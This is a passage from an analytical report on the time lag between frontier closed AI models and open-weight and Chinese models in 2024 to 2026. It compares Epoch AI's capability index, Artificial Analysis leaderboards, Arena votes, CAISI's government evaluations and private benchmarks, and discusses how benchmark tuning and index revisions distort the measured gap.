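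The lags fell from more than a year to between one and three and a half months, and stayed there from July 2024 to January 2025. They then rose to seven and a half months by December 2025, and in 2026 they have mostly been between four and a half and eight months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 separate benchmarks, also found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

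Release-day figures leave out the time between releases, so the next table gives averages over all days in each half-year, using the same scores. These averages are not Epoch AI's, and they don't use its bootstrap. In place of the bootstrap, the middle column treats an open-weight model as level with any model that scores up to three points higher. For the period of the May 2026 estimate, this gives 4.3 months, close to Epoch AI's four.

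| Average lag in months | Open-weight, exact scores | Open-weight, within three points | Chinese, exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 12.6 | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| July to December 2024 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 9.9 |
| January to June 2025 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| July to December 2025 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| January to June 2026 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 6.6 |

The exact figures for early 2024 may be too low, because the September edition starts in 2023 and can't show whether a model before GPT-4 had already passed the followers. The exact open-weight figure for 2026 is somewhat above the six months that Epoch AI found with its stricter rule, so the levels are approximate. But in every column, the lag shrank until early 2025 and then grew for about a year.

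This is better evidence of widening than the step from three months to four, but it depends on what we compare 2026 with. The lag was unusually short in the first half of 2025 because DeepSeek-R1, which came out soon after o1, was the best open-weight model for 128 of the 181 days. The whole of 2025 is a safer baseline because it includes six open-weight records. The average lag that year was 4.9 months with exact scores and 1.7 months with the three-point rule, still two to three months shorter than in the first half of 2026.

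The growth in the lag since 2025 is probably more than measurement error in the scores, since it appears under both a strict and a generous rule. But only three open-weight records fall in the first half of 2026, and the next one, Kimi K3, reduced the lag again. One more release like it could undo most of the increase. The followers were clearly closer to the leaders in 2026 than in the first half of 2024, before AI did much to help build AI.

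The lag grew in 2025 mainly because the followers improved slowly after the release of DeepSeek-R1. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the compounding argument, which also implies that the lag should grow because the leaders speed up. Between R1's release in January 2025 and Kimi K2.5's in January 2026, the frontier rose by 12.4 points, slightly less than its usual pace, while the best open-weight score rose by only 8.5. In the following six months, up to the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, the open-weight record rose by 9.1 points and the frontier by 7.4.

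### The speed of the frontier and the turnover at the top

Epoch AI finds that a straight line fits the frontier's progress well across 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If AI assistance were making the leaders much faster, the line should be bending upwards. Models without reasoning, from GPT-4 onwards, improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis puts the change of pace in April 2024, with growth 90% faster afterwards. Both dates come before coding agents spread through the leading companies, so the agents' help can't explain the faster growth.

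The frontier may have accelerated a second time, but the evidence is weak. It rose at 12.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and at 18.2 from there to Claude Fable 5. That is 1.4 times as fast, the same ratio METR found when it included models from all developers in its study of Anthropic. However, no model released in the nine weeks after Claude Fable 5 beats it in the September table. If we measure up to 13 August instead of stopping at its record, the later rate drops to 14.4, close to the long-run trend. The table also excludes unreleased models, which may be further ahead.

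The lead has changed often so far, though compounding should also make the company in front harder to overtake. GPT-4 held the lead for about a year, and Epoch AI reports that no model since has held it for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

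The leading model changed 17 times in Epoch AI's September table, but in eight of those cases OpenAI replaced its own model. The lead passed between companies only nine times, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI regained the lead within three months the first four times it lost it. Anthropic then took the lead in June 2026 and still held it in mid-August.

Some of these changes are too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, while the interval around a typical score is several points wide. A slightly different set of benchmarks could have produced fewer changes, or different ones. Still, a company that was pulling away from its closest rivals would have built a lead larger than the error, and none had by August 2026. But all three companies have strong models and a lot of compute, so they may be getting similar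 amounts of help from AI. In that case, the lead could keep changing among them even while compounding gains put all three further ahead of everyone else.

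## Public leaderboards and human preference votes

Analysts outside Epoch AI have mostly estimated the lag from public leaderboards. For each open-weight model, they find the first closed model that scored at least as well and count the time between the two releases. They disagree about whether the lag shrank or grew, largely because the leaderboards use different tests.

Raschka applied this method in December 2026 and found lags of roughly two to six months, with no clear trend. His scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Like the ECI, this index puts models released years apart on one scale.

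| Open-weight model | Weights public | First closed model at that score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | GPT-4o | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1-preview | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

Raschka names the closed model for the last two releases. For the other three, the table lists the model released on the date the lag starts.

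Amazon Ergo led only among American open-weight models. It scored 323, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model on 3 December. Without Ergo, the lag shrank from 130 days to 95 and then to 64, but Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024. None of the five models came out between January 2025 and July 2026, when the lag on the ECI grew, so they are not evidence for or against that growth. The lags are also measured on release day, when they are shortest. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

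### A series that narrows

In June 2026, Yaroslav Bulatov (yaroslavvb on GitHub) covered many more releases and found that the lag had narrowed. Of 324 open-weight models, he kept the 23 that had beaten every earlier one. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model when he collected the data, was 3.4 months behind.

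He used another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of scores on current tests. For several models the two Artificial Analysis scales give very different lags from the ECI:

| Lag in months | Progress Index (Raschka) | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | ECI, exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.3 | | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | | 9.8 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | | 1.1 |
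| GLM-5.2 | | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 (to release of weights) | 3.1 | | 4.7 |

All three columns use nearly the same rule for dating a match, so the differences come mainly from the scores. On the ECI, the DeepSeek models of winter 2024–25 were close to the frontier and the Chinese models of 2026 were further back. On the Artificial Analysis figures, the 2026 models were closer to the frontier than the DeepSeek models had been.

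yaroslavvb's series is less reliable in its early years. The Intelligence Index uses tests hard enough to separate 2026 models, and models from 2023 and 2024 fail most of them. When two models both score near zero, a few lucky answers can decide which one ranks higher, and therefore which closed model an open-weight model appears to match. yaroslavvb warns that this makes the order of the 2023 models noisy. He removed one model, Solar Mini, by hand because it ranked above open-weight models that were plainly stronger at the time.

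The measured lag also depends on the kind of task. More than a third of the index consisted of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. DeepSeek-V3 was released before developers focused on such tasks. The long lag of December 2024 may therefore be accurate for agentic work but far too long for question-answering, which was what people mostly used models for at the time. The ECI draws on a wider range of tests, including older ones on which the 2024 models had mid-range scores, so it is the better guide to how the lag changed between 2024 and 2026.

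### Why scores from different versions don't compare

yaroslavvb did avoid a more serious error by scoring every model on one version of the Intelligence Index, version 4.1. Artificial Analysis revises the index when its tests become too easy, and each revision moves the scores of models that haven't changed.

| Score | Version 4.0 (April 2026) | Version 4.1 (June and July 2026) | Version 4.3 (October 2026) |
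|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | |
| Kimi K3 | | 57 | 44 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | | | 55 |

In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) showed Kimi K2.6 trailing GPT-5.5 by 6 points. By June, Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced three tests with harder ones, removed a fourth and changed how the tests were weighted, and the same two models were 12 points apart. Comparing the two announcements would therefore suggest that the gap had doubled in seven weeks. The revision also put DeepSeek V4 Pro ahead of Kimi K2.6. Time lags depend on the order of the scores, so a change of version can change them too.

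Kimi K3 scored 57 on the index in July. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 in October, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, but this was on a newer version of the index, where it was 11 points ahead of Kimi K3. Kimi K3's score fell partly because of a new edition of Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, on which it scored only 13%. The top score on the index also fell, from 60 in June to 58 in October, although the best model available had not become worse.

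By November the index had replaced or revised all nine evaluations it used in June. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the nine that make up version 5.0.1. For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index instead, as Raschka did.

### How Llama 3.1 405B was both 71 days and 16 months behind

OpenAI released the first GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B about 16 months (497 days) later. If Llama is matched to that model, its lag was seven times the one Raschka gives.

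Both figures are correct. The 71 days answer the question of how long closed models had already been at Llama's level when Meta released it. The 16 months answer the question of how long people had to wait for a model that they could download and that was better than GPT-4. (On Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, Llama 3.1 405B was the first.)

The two answers are so far apart because the frontier rose little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI built GPT-4o and its predecessor GPT-4 Turbo mainly to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4. The models released over those 14 months therefore had similar scores, and Llama passed nearly all of them at once. If Llama had scored slightly below GPT-4, Raschka's method would also have given about 16 months.

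The 71 days are the right figure to compare with Kimi K3's 95 when asking whether the leaders are pulling away. The 16 months are more useful for estimating how long a new ability stays with the companies that first developed it. Comparing 16 months for 2024 with 95 days for 2026 would make the lag seem to have collapsed, mostly because the two figures measure different things.

### Whether followers catch up faster in each era

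Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis measure how long it takes to catch up with a fixed model, as the 16-month figure does. They argue that a benchmark can distinguish only between models of its own time, so they divide the period into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and compare each era's models on tests from that era.

In the reasoning era, the updated DeepSeek-R1 caught up with o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

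This is thin evidence for a halving. Three eras allow only two comparisons, and half of 8.5 months is about 4.3, not six. The first comparison is also uncertain. The open-weight model that closed the gap in the early scaling era, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 86, while its target, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 75.7. Given that margin, an untested open-weight model may well have reached the target earlier, and a shorter lag in that era would weaken the trend.

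The leaders also released models far more often in the later eras. Cloutier and colleagues put the average interval between leading releases at 213 days in the early scaling era and 51 days in the agentic era. More frequent releases tend to be smaller improvements, so a follower can match each one sooner without getting any closer to the newest model.

They explain that the gap opens when a leading company makes a research advance, and closes as other developers work out what it did and copy it. If so, the lag should widen at the start of each era even if AI plays no part in research, so one episode of widening is weak evidence of compounding. But these cycles don't fit the ECI well. The lag on the ECI was shortest in January 2025, four months after o1-preview opened the reasoning era, when followers should have had little time to catch up.

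Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis tests about five weeks after Fable's release, but the firm still prefers Fable for its daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this partly to better products built around Fable and partly to the limits of public benchmarks, which developers can train for.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the lag at about 4.4 months in September 2026. Mozilla fitted a trend to METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete, with task length measured by the time people need. This estimate is close to Epoch AI's deliberately generous estimate of four months for early 2026. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. A single estimate also can't show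 how the lag changed over time.

### Percentage gaps and the ceiling of a test

According to Mint, Bloomberg Intelligence compared Chinese and American models using scores from LiveBench, a public leaderboard of tests with checkable answers. It found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 15% early in 2026, by 9% in May and by 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4.

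A percentage gap like this shrinks as the models approach the maximum score, even if the follower gains no ground. The formula behind the ECI shows how. Suppose a leader is always one unit of capability ahead of a follower on a test with a slope of 1, and both improve at the same steady pace:

| Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap in points | Gap as a share of the leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
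| 50% | 73% | 23 | 32% |
| 88% | 95% | 7 | 8% |
| 95% | 98% | 3 | 3% |

The follower's time lag is the same in every row, but the score gap shrinks because the leader has fewer questions left to get right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which presents a method for combining many tests into one scale, notes that most AI benchmarks saturate in this way within years or even months.

The ceiling can explain only part of the fall on LiveBench, because a score of 83.4 still leaves some room. Even if the leading model had scored as little as 60 early in the year, the same formula implies that the ceiling alone would have reduced a 15% gap only to about 7%. The rest of the fall must reflect a real gain on these tests. In the second half of 2026, Kimi K3 also came closer to the frontier on the ECI, as did Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, so the best Chinese models plausibly did gain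 ground. The leaders were then getting more help from AI than ever before, although many of the models built with that help were not yet public.

But the drop from 9% to 3% followed a single release, and only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese. LiveBench is also public, so developers can tune their models to tests like it.

### What people's votes measure

On Arena, a website for comparing AI models, a user asks a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores similar to chess Elo ratings. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, uses these scores to compare closed models with open-weight ones and American models with Chinese ones. The last column below converts each gap into the share of votes the leading model should win on the usual Elo scale, leaving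 out ties.

| Comparison | Date | Gap in points | Gap in percent | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed and open-weight | May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Closed and open-weight | August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| Closed and open-weight | March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
| American and Chinese | February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| American and Chinese | March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

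Percentage gaps between Elo scores have little meaning because only the difference in points affects the expected votes. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's score without changing any prediction, but the 3.4% gap would become 2.0%.

Stanford HAI concludes that the open-weight gap reopened in 2025 but that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". In both cases, however, the scores nearly converged and then separated again. Open-weight models almost caught up in August 2024 and Chinese models in February 2025, but each group was about 40 to 50 points behind by March 2026. The Chinese gap was small compared with 2023 but had grown since early 2025.

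Roughly converted into time, the gaps agree with the ECI. The top American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a gap of 49 points equals six and a half months, and a gap of 39 points equals a little over five. The Chinese models' gap in February 2025 equaled less than a month.

Votes are an uncertain measure of ability, however, because people also reward style. A voter who can't check a proof or code may choose the answer that is longer, better laid out or more confident. Stanford HAI used Arena scores with style control, which corrects statistically for such features, but only for the ones it includes. Many questions are also easy enough that both models answer them correctly, which leaves voters little except style to judge. A leading model that improves on hard research problems gains few votes as a result, so Arena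 can understate its lead, much as a test that is too easy does.

Developers can also adapt to Arena. Research cited by Stanford HAI found that training on more Arena-style conversations raises scores on tests derived from Arena, and that developers could test model variants privately.

Arena has since added a leaderboard for agentic work that doesn't use votes. According to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, it assesses models in real working sessions by how often their commands fail and whether users confirm that a task is done, praise the model, complain or have to correct it. In November 2026, after more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall. It had ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index two weeks earlier.

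## Tests that developers could not prepare for

Developers can raise a model's score on a public test without making the model better at anything else. The crudest way is to train on the test's questions and answers. This can happen by accident, because developers gather training data from the web, where copies of well-known tests circulate. A developer can also train on thousands of similar tasks, or build several versions of a model and release the one with the best scores. Much of this is ordinary engineering, but it makes the score a worse guide to how the model will do on new tasks.

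Such tuning distorts the measured lag only if followers do more of it than leaders. Suppose a follower's model is as good as the frontier of nine months ago, but tuning lifts its score to where the frontier stood five months ago. A public test then shows a lag of five months instead of nine. If the follower tunes equally hard every year, the lag will always look too short, but any growth in it should still be visible. But if followers tuned harder in 2026 than in 2024, they could seem to keep up while they were falling behind.

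Held-out tests are an imperfect check on this. Developers can't see the tasks, but they can still practise on similar ones, and some held-out tests are less private than others. For each test, the question is whether the lag between leading and following models grew or was always longer than on public tests.

### What CAISI found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests Chinese models against American ones. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind the frontier.

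CAISI scores models with nearly the same formula as the ECI, but it fits the formula to single tasks rather than whole benchmarks and gives every task the same slope. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points above it solves the task 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

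By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The 2.2-month lag that yaroslavvb reported on the Intelligence Index is almost the same. But on CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Tuning and DeepSeek's choice of tests are both possible reasons for the difference. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's five science and mathematics tests, all of them public. It trailed by 16 points on PortBench, a private test that CAISI built, and by 17 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. But secrecy can't explain why it also trailed by 14 points on a cyber test that DeepSeek hadn't reported, because that test was public.

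CAISI's way of dating a match also lengthens the lag it reports. It counts from the release of an older model that performs similarly, which combines release dating with a loose rule for a match. The same combination increased Kimi K2.6's lag on the ECI from 5 months to 8.4. But CAISI also fitted trend lines to the American and Chinese records, and these too were roughly eight months apart, so dating is unlikely to explain the whole difference from Epoch AI's figures.

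The next evaluation found a shorter lag. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026, and it was similar in overall capabilities to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That makes the lag about six months.

### Two tests of software engineering

CAISI tests software engineering with both a public benchmark and a private one. SWE-bench Verified, the public one, asks models to fix real problems in well-known open-source programs. PortBench asks them to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden checks determine the score. These are the results in percent from the two 2026 evaluations:

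| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |

GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 12 points on the public test and by 19 on the private one. The public gap is smaller mostly because that test's maximum score limits how far ahead Opus 4.8 can be. Measured in odds, which adjust for this limit, Opus 4.8 leads by a factor of 2.2 on both tests. The wider private gap is therefore not strong evidence that GLM-5.2 was tuned to the public test.

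For other pairs of models, the gap does differ between benchmarks. GPT-5.5's odds of success are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified but about five times as high on PortBench. Opus 4.6's odds are 1.2 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified and 2.1 times as high on PortBench. The odds are only a rough guide on PortBench because it gives partial credit. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, whereas CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

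Leading developers may also tune their models to public tests. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's score rose by eight points on the public test but by less than one on the private test. Anthropic may have tuned to tests like SWE-bench Verified, or its model may have improved at repairs but not at translation between languages. OpenAI and Anthropic also rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Public and private scores can differ because the tests measure different skills, so it would take several private tests to attribute the difference to tuning.

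### Whether the lag grew on CAISI's tests

CAISI writes that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, which suggests a fairly steady lag. Its chart of V4 Pro prompted a claim that the gap is widening, but CAISI doesn't make that claim in its text.

V4 Pro was 460 points below GPT-5.5 on the chart, but 261 of those points separate GPT-5.5 from Opus 4.6, which was less than three months older. The large point gap therefore does not by itself show that the time lag grew.

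The lag between the fitted lines could still widen over time if the American line were steeper. But each line is fitted to the few models that set a record for their country, so one strong or weak release can change its slope. When it evaluated GLM-5.2, CAISI drew a band around each line to show which straight trends the data allow. The data are compatible with a constant lag if two parallel lines fit, one in each band, but CAISI does not report testing this.

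Comparing evaluations doesn't show widening either. The estimated lag fell from eight months in April to six in June, but CAISI changed the tests in between. It based its estimate on 16 benchmarks for V4 Pro and 15 for GLM-5.2, and the later set left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly. Removing that test could have shortened the estimated lag noticeably, because CAISI had given each of five subjects equal weight and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine it reported.

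CAISI's 2025 evaluations reported scores but did not estimate the lag in months. In September, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost all the benchmarks, and it solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. In December, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on 6 November, and called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

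We can roughly estimate Kimi K2 Thinking's lag by converting its scores to log-odds and giving each subject equal weight. By this measure, it was about level with Claude Opus 4, which was five and a half months older. Kimi was well ahead in mathematics and behind in software engineering and cyber tasks. The true lag may have been longer, because the comparison didn't include OpenAI's o3, which is older than Opus 4 and outscores Kimi K2 Thinking on the ECI. CAISI's tests therefore suggest a lag of at least five or six months in November 2025, eight in April 2026 and six in June. These estimates are too close together, and the tests too different, to establish a trend.

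### How far to trust CAISI

Critics can object that CAISI relies on tests nobody else can inspect and belongs to a government with a stake in the answer. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". The administration has also instructed CAISI to assess the state of international AI competition.

CAISI may also not be free to publish all its assessments. In an August 2026 letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, noted that CAISI had lost two leaders between April and July. He also cited press reports that someone had blocked it from publishing assessments of models. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, and he asked for an explanation of these reports without proving them. But if officials can hold back an evaluation,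 the published ones may not be a fair sample, even if CAISI carries out each one carefully.

The evaluations contain several safeguards. CAISI committed to its tests for V4 Pro before it saw the results, so it couldn't drop those on which DeepSeek did well. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with the settings their developers recommend. To check for errors in its setup, it reproduced DeepSeek's and Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai; the scores would have been 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also reported results that favour the Chinese models, including that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

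Committing to a set of tests in advance does not guarantee that the set is fair. In the V4 Pro evaluation, cyber, software engineering and abstract reasoning made up three-fifths of the weight. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 in all three but was about level with it in science and mathematics. A different but equally reasonable set of subjects would have given a shorter lag. However, both models scored above 90% on all three mathematics tests, so those tests could hardly have shown any large difference in ability.

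CAISI also limited how much text a model could process in each agentic task, which penalises models that need more text to reach the same result. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, it switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, to measure the models' full ability. This is reasonable for measuring what developers can build, but it makes the American models look somewhat better than the versions on sale.

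People outside the government, using other private tests, have found lags about as long as those CAISI reported, which is the best reason to take its figures seriously.

### Private and public tests side by side

The widest comparison is the analysis of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, that found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1. In spring 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The public benchmarks therefore understated the lag by almost a factor of two.

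The analysts divided each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of 5%, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a step and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several steps in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed in January 2025, and each of these counts as a lag of 4.3 months.

This method tends to give longer lags than a comparison of exact scores. Suppose closed models reached 40% in January, 45% in March and 47% in May. If the best open-weight model then jumps from 38% to 47% in September, the method records lags of eight and six months, but the new model is only four months behind at release. The private figure of eight to ten months therefore shouldn't be compared with the ECI's estimate of about five months at the time. The public and private figures can be compared with each other because the analysts computed both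 the same way.

The analysis also provides the clearest evidence on whether the lag changed. Since January 2025, it has grown on both public and private tests. If followers had only tuned less to public tests after that date, the lag would have grown on those tests but not on the private ones. The two sets share no benchmarks, so a quirk of one or two tests is unlikely to explain the growth. This supports the evidence from the ECI, which also shows the lag growing over the same period.

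The data have some weaknesses. Many of the early public scores came from the developers themselves. Few benchmarks have been run on every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the judgements about whether an untested model would have passed a step sooner, and the analysts overruled some of them. Closed models also tend to be tested more often, which gives them more chances to pass a step early through luck. The private tests differ from the public ones in subject. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so a real weakness in reasoning would look the same as a lack of tuning.

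Some of the private lag may also come from how the models were hosted. To keep their tasks secret, METR, Epoch AI and the team behind WeirdML, one of the private tests, avoid Chinese developers' own services. They use other companies that host the open weights and promise not to store the data. These hosts can introduce faults that evaluators may not notice, which would lower a model's scores slightly and make the private lag look too long. But CAISI ran the weights itself and still found V4 Pro about eight months behind, so bad hosting is unlikely to be the main cause.

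Private tests can also favour closed models. Evaluators normally have to send the tasks to these models through a cloud service, which may expose the tasks to the models' developers. ARC-AGI's tasks have been exposed in this way to some extent, and OpenAI has had access to problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems. If leaders benefited from this, they passed the steps earlier than they otherwise would have, and the figures from private tests overstate the lag.

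*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), an earlier study of WeirdML alone, found no sign that the lag was shrinking. WeirdML gives models unusual machine learning problems that require them to study the data and write working code. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on these tasks. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months after o1-preview but didn't match it, and neither did R1's May 2025 update. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then roughly equalled DeepSeek's models without passing them. Eleven months after o1-preview came out, no open-weight model had matched it.

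On the ECI, by contrast, R1 was only about one month behind when it came out. The sharp narrowing of early 2025 may therefore have been partly an effect of public tests, although the 17-benchmark analysis found some narrowing on private ones too. WeirdML doesn't show that the lag grew, either. The lag was more than a year for GPT-4 and at least 11 months for o1-preview, which is about the same, though the second figure was still rising when the study ended. The authors call their conclusions tentative. WeirdML is also one of the eight private tests in the later analysis, so the two studies aren't independent.

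### Kimi K3 on its own tests and on other people's

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. On these, as scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Opus 4.8 was then seven weeks old, Fable 5 five weeks and GPT-5.6 Sol one week. Outside tests gave a wide range of lags:

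| Test | Kimi K3's result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's 35 benchmarks | Ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on most, behind Claude Fable 5 on most | About 1 month |
| Intelligence Index | Third, behind those two models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| ECI (September 2026 scores) | 157.3 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture test | Best open-weight model | About 7 months |
| FrontierMath | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |

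The lag is longest on the two tests that Moonshot had the least chance to prepare for, but it also depends on the subject. scaling01 notes that Moonshot's list contained no serious mathematics tests, and that 24 of the 35 covered vision or agentic work. A model that is weak at mathematics will do badly on FrontierMath even if its developer never tuned it to any test. The FrontierMath comparison is also with an OpenAI model, which may have benefited from OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems. K3 did well on some outside tests, coming first on a leaderboard for designing web pages and matching Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips.

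The furniture test is more informative about tuning, because Moonshot did test vision. Epoch AI assembled three pieces of IKEA furniture with deliberate mistakes and took 60 photos at different stages, including some photos of correct work. The models got the official manual, a tool for enlarging the photos and a programming tool, and had to find the faulty step and describe the error. The best score rose from 28% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 80% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were about seven months behind. IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with a lag of about 4.4 months for K3's general capability.

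Twelve of Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks test vision. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, so it must have won on at least seven of those twelve. A general weakness in vision therefore doesn't fully explain why K3 was so much further behind on the furniture test. Spatial reasoning from photos may be a separate weakness, or Moonshot may have tuned the model to familiar kinds of picture tests.

But the test used only 60 photos, so a model that judges half of them correctly has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The frontier was rising by about five points a month, so the lag could easily be two months longer or shorter than seven. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini* quotes Epoch AI's caution that it is hard to tell how far the results apply to other physical tasks. The group of followers was also unusually small, because neither DeepSeek V4 Pro nor GLM-5.3 accepts images.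 The test measured the lag only once, so it can't show whether the lag grew.

The first results from outside tests can exaggerate the shortfall. Before K3 had an ECI score, scaling01 predicted a score of 158.3 from the model's place on the Intelligence Index. A day later, a calculation from the few tests available gave only 155.5, which made K3 look much weaker than the index had implied. By September, with more results, Epoch AI's table listed K3 at 157.3, about a point below the prediction.

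The trend also differs between indexes. After K3's release, scaling01 fitted lines to the American and Chinese records. The lines converge on the Intelligence Index, with Chinese models ahead by late 2027, but never cross on the ECI. Chinese developers' scores on the Intelligence Index began to rise faster than American ones between August and October 2025. The possible reasons scaling01 lists include distillation and how easily developers can train for the skills the index measures. If developers did train more for those skills from then on, at least part of the narrowing on leaderboards since late 2025 would not be real. But followers could also have gained faster because repeating an advance is easier than making one, and scaling01 concedes that the fast-rising Chinese developers may just have been lucky.

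Repeated held-out tests of K3 and its successors could help settle this, but few results exist. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, covers only cyber tasks, on which K3 scored significantly below the leaders. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 fell from third to ninth place on the Intelligence Index by mid-September. Newer American models had overtaken it, so the fall isn't evidence that K3 was tuned to the index's tests. The lag narrowed on LiveBench and the Progress Index in the second half of 2026, but no broad test has yet checked whether it also narrowed on tasks that developers hadn't seen.

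## Cyber security tests

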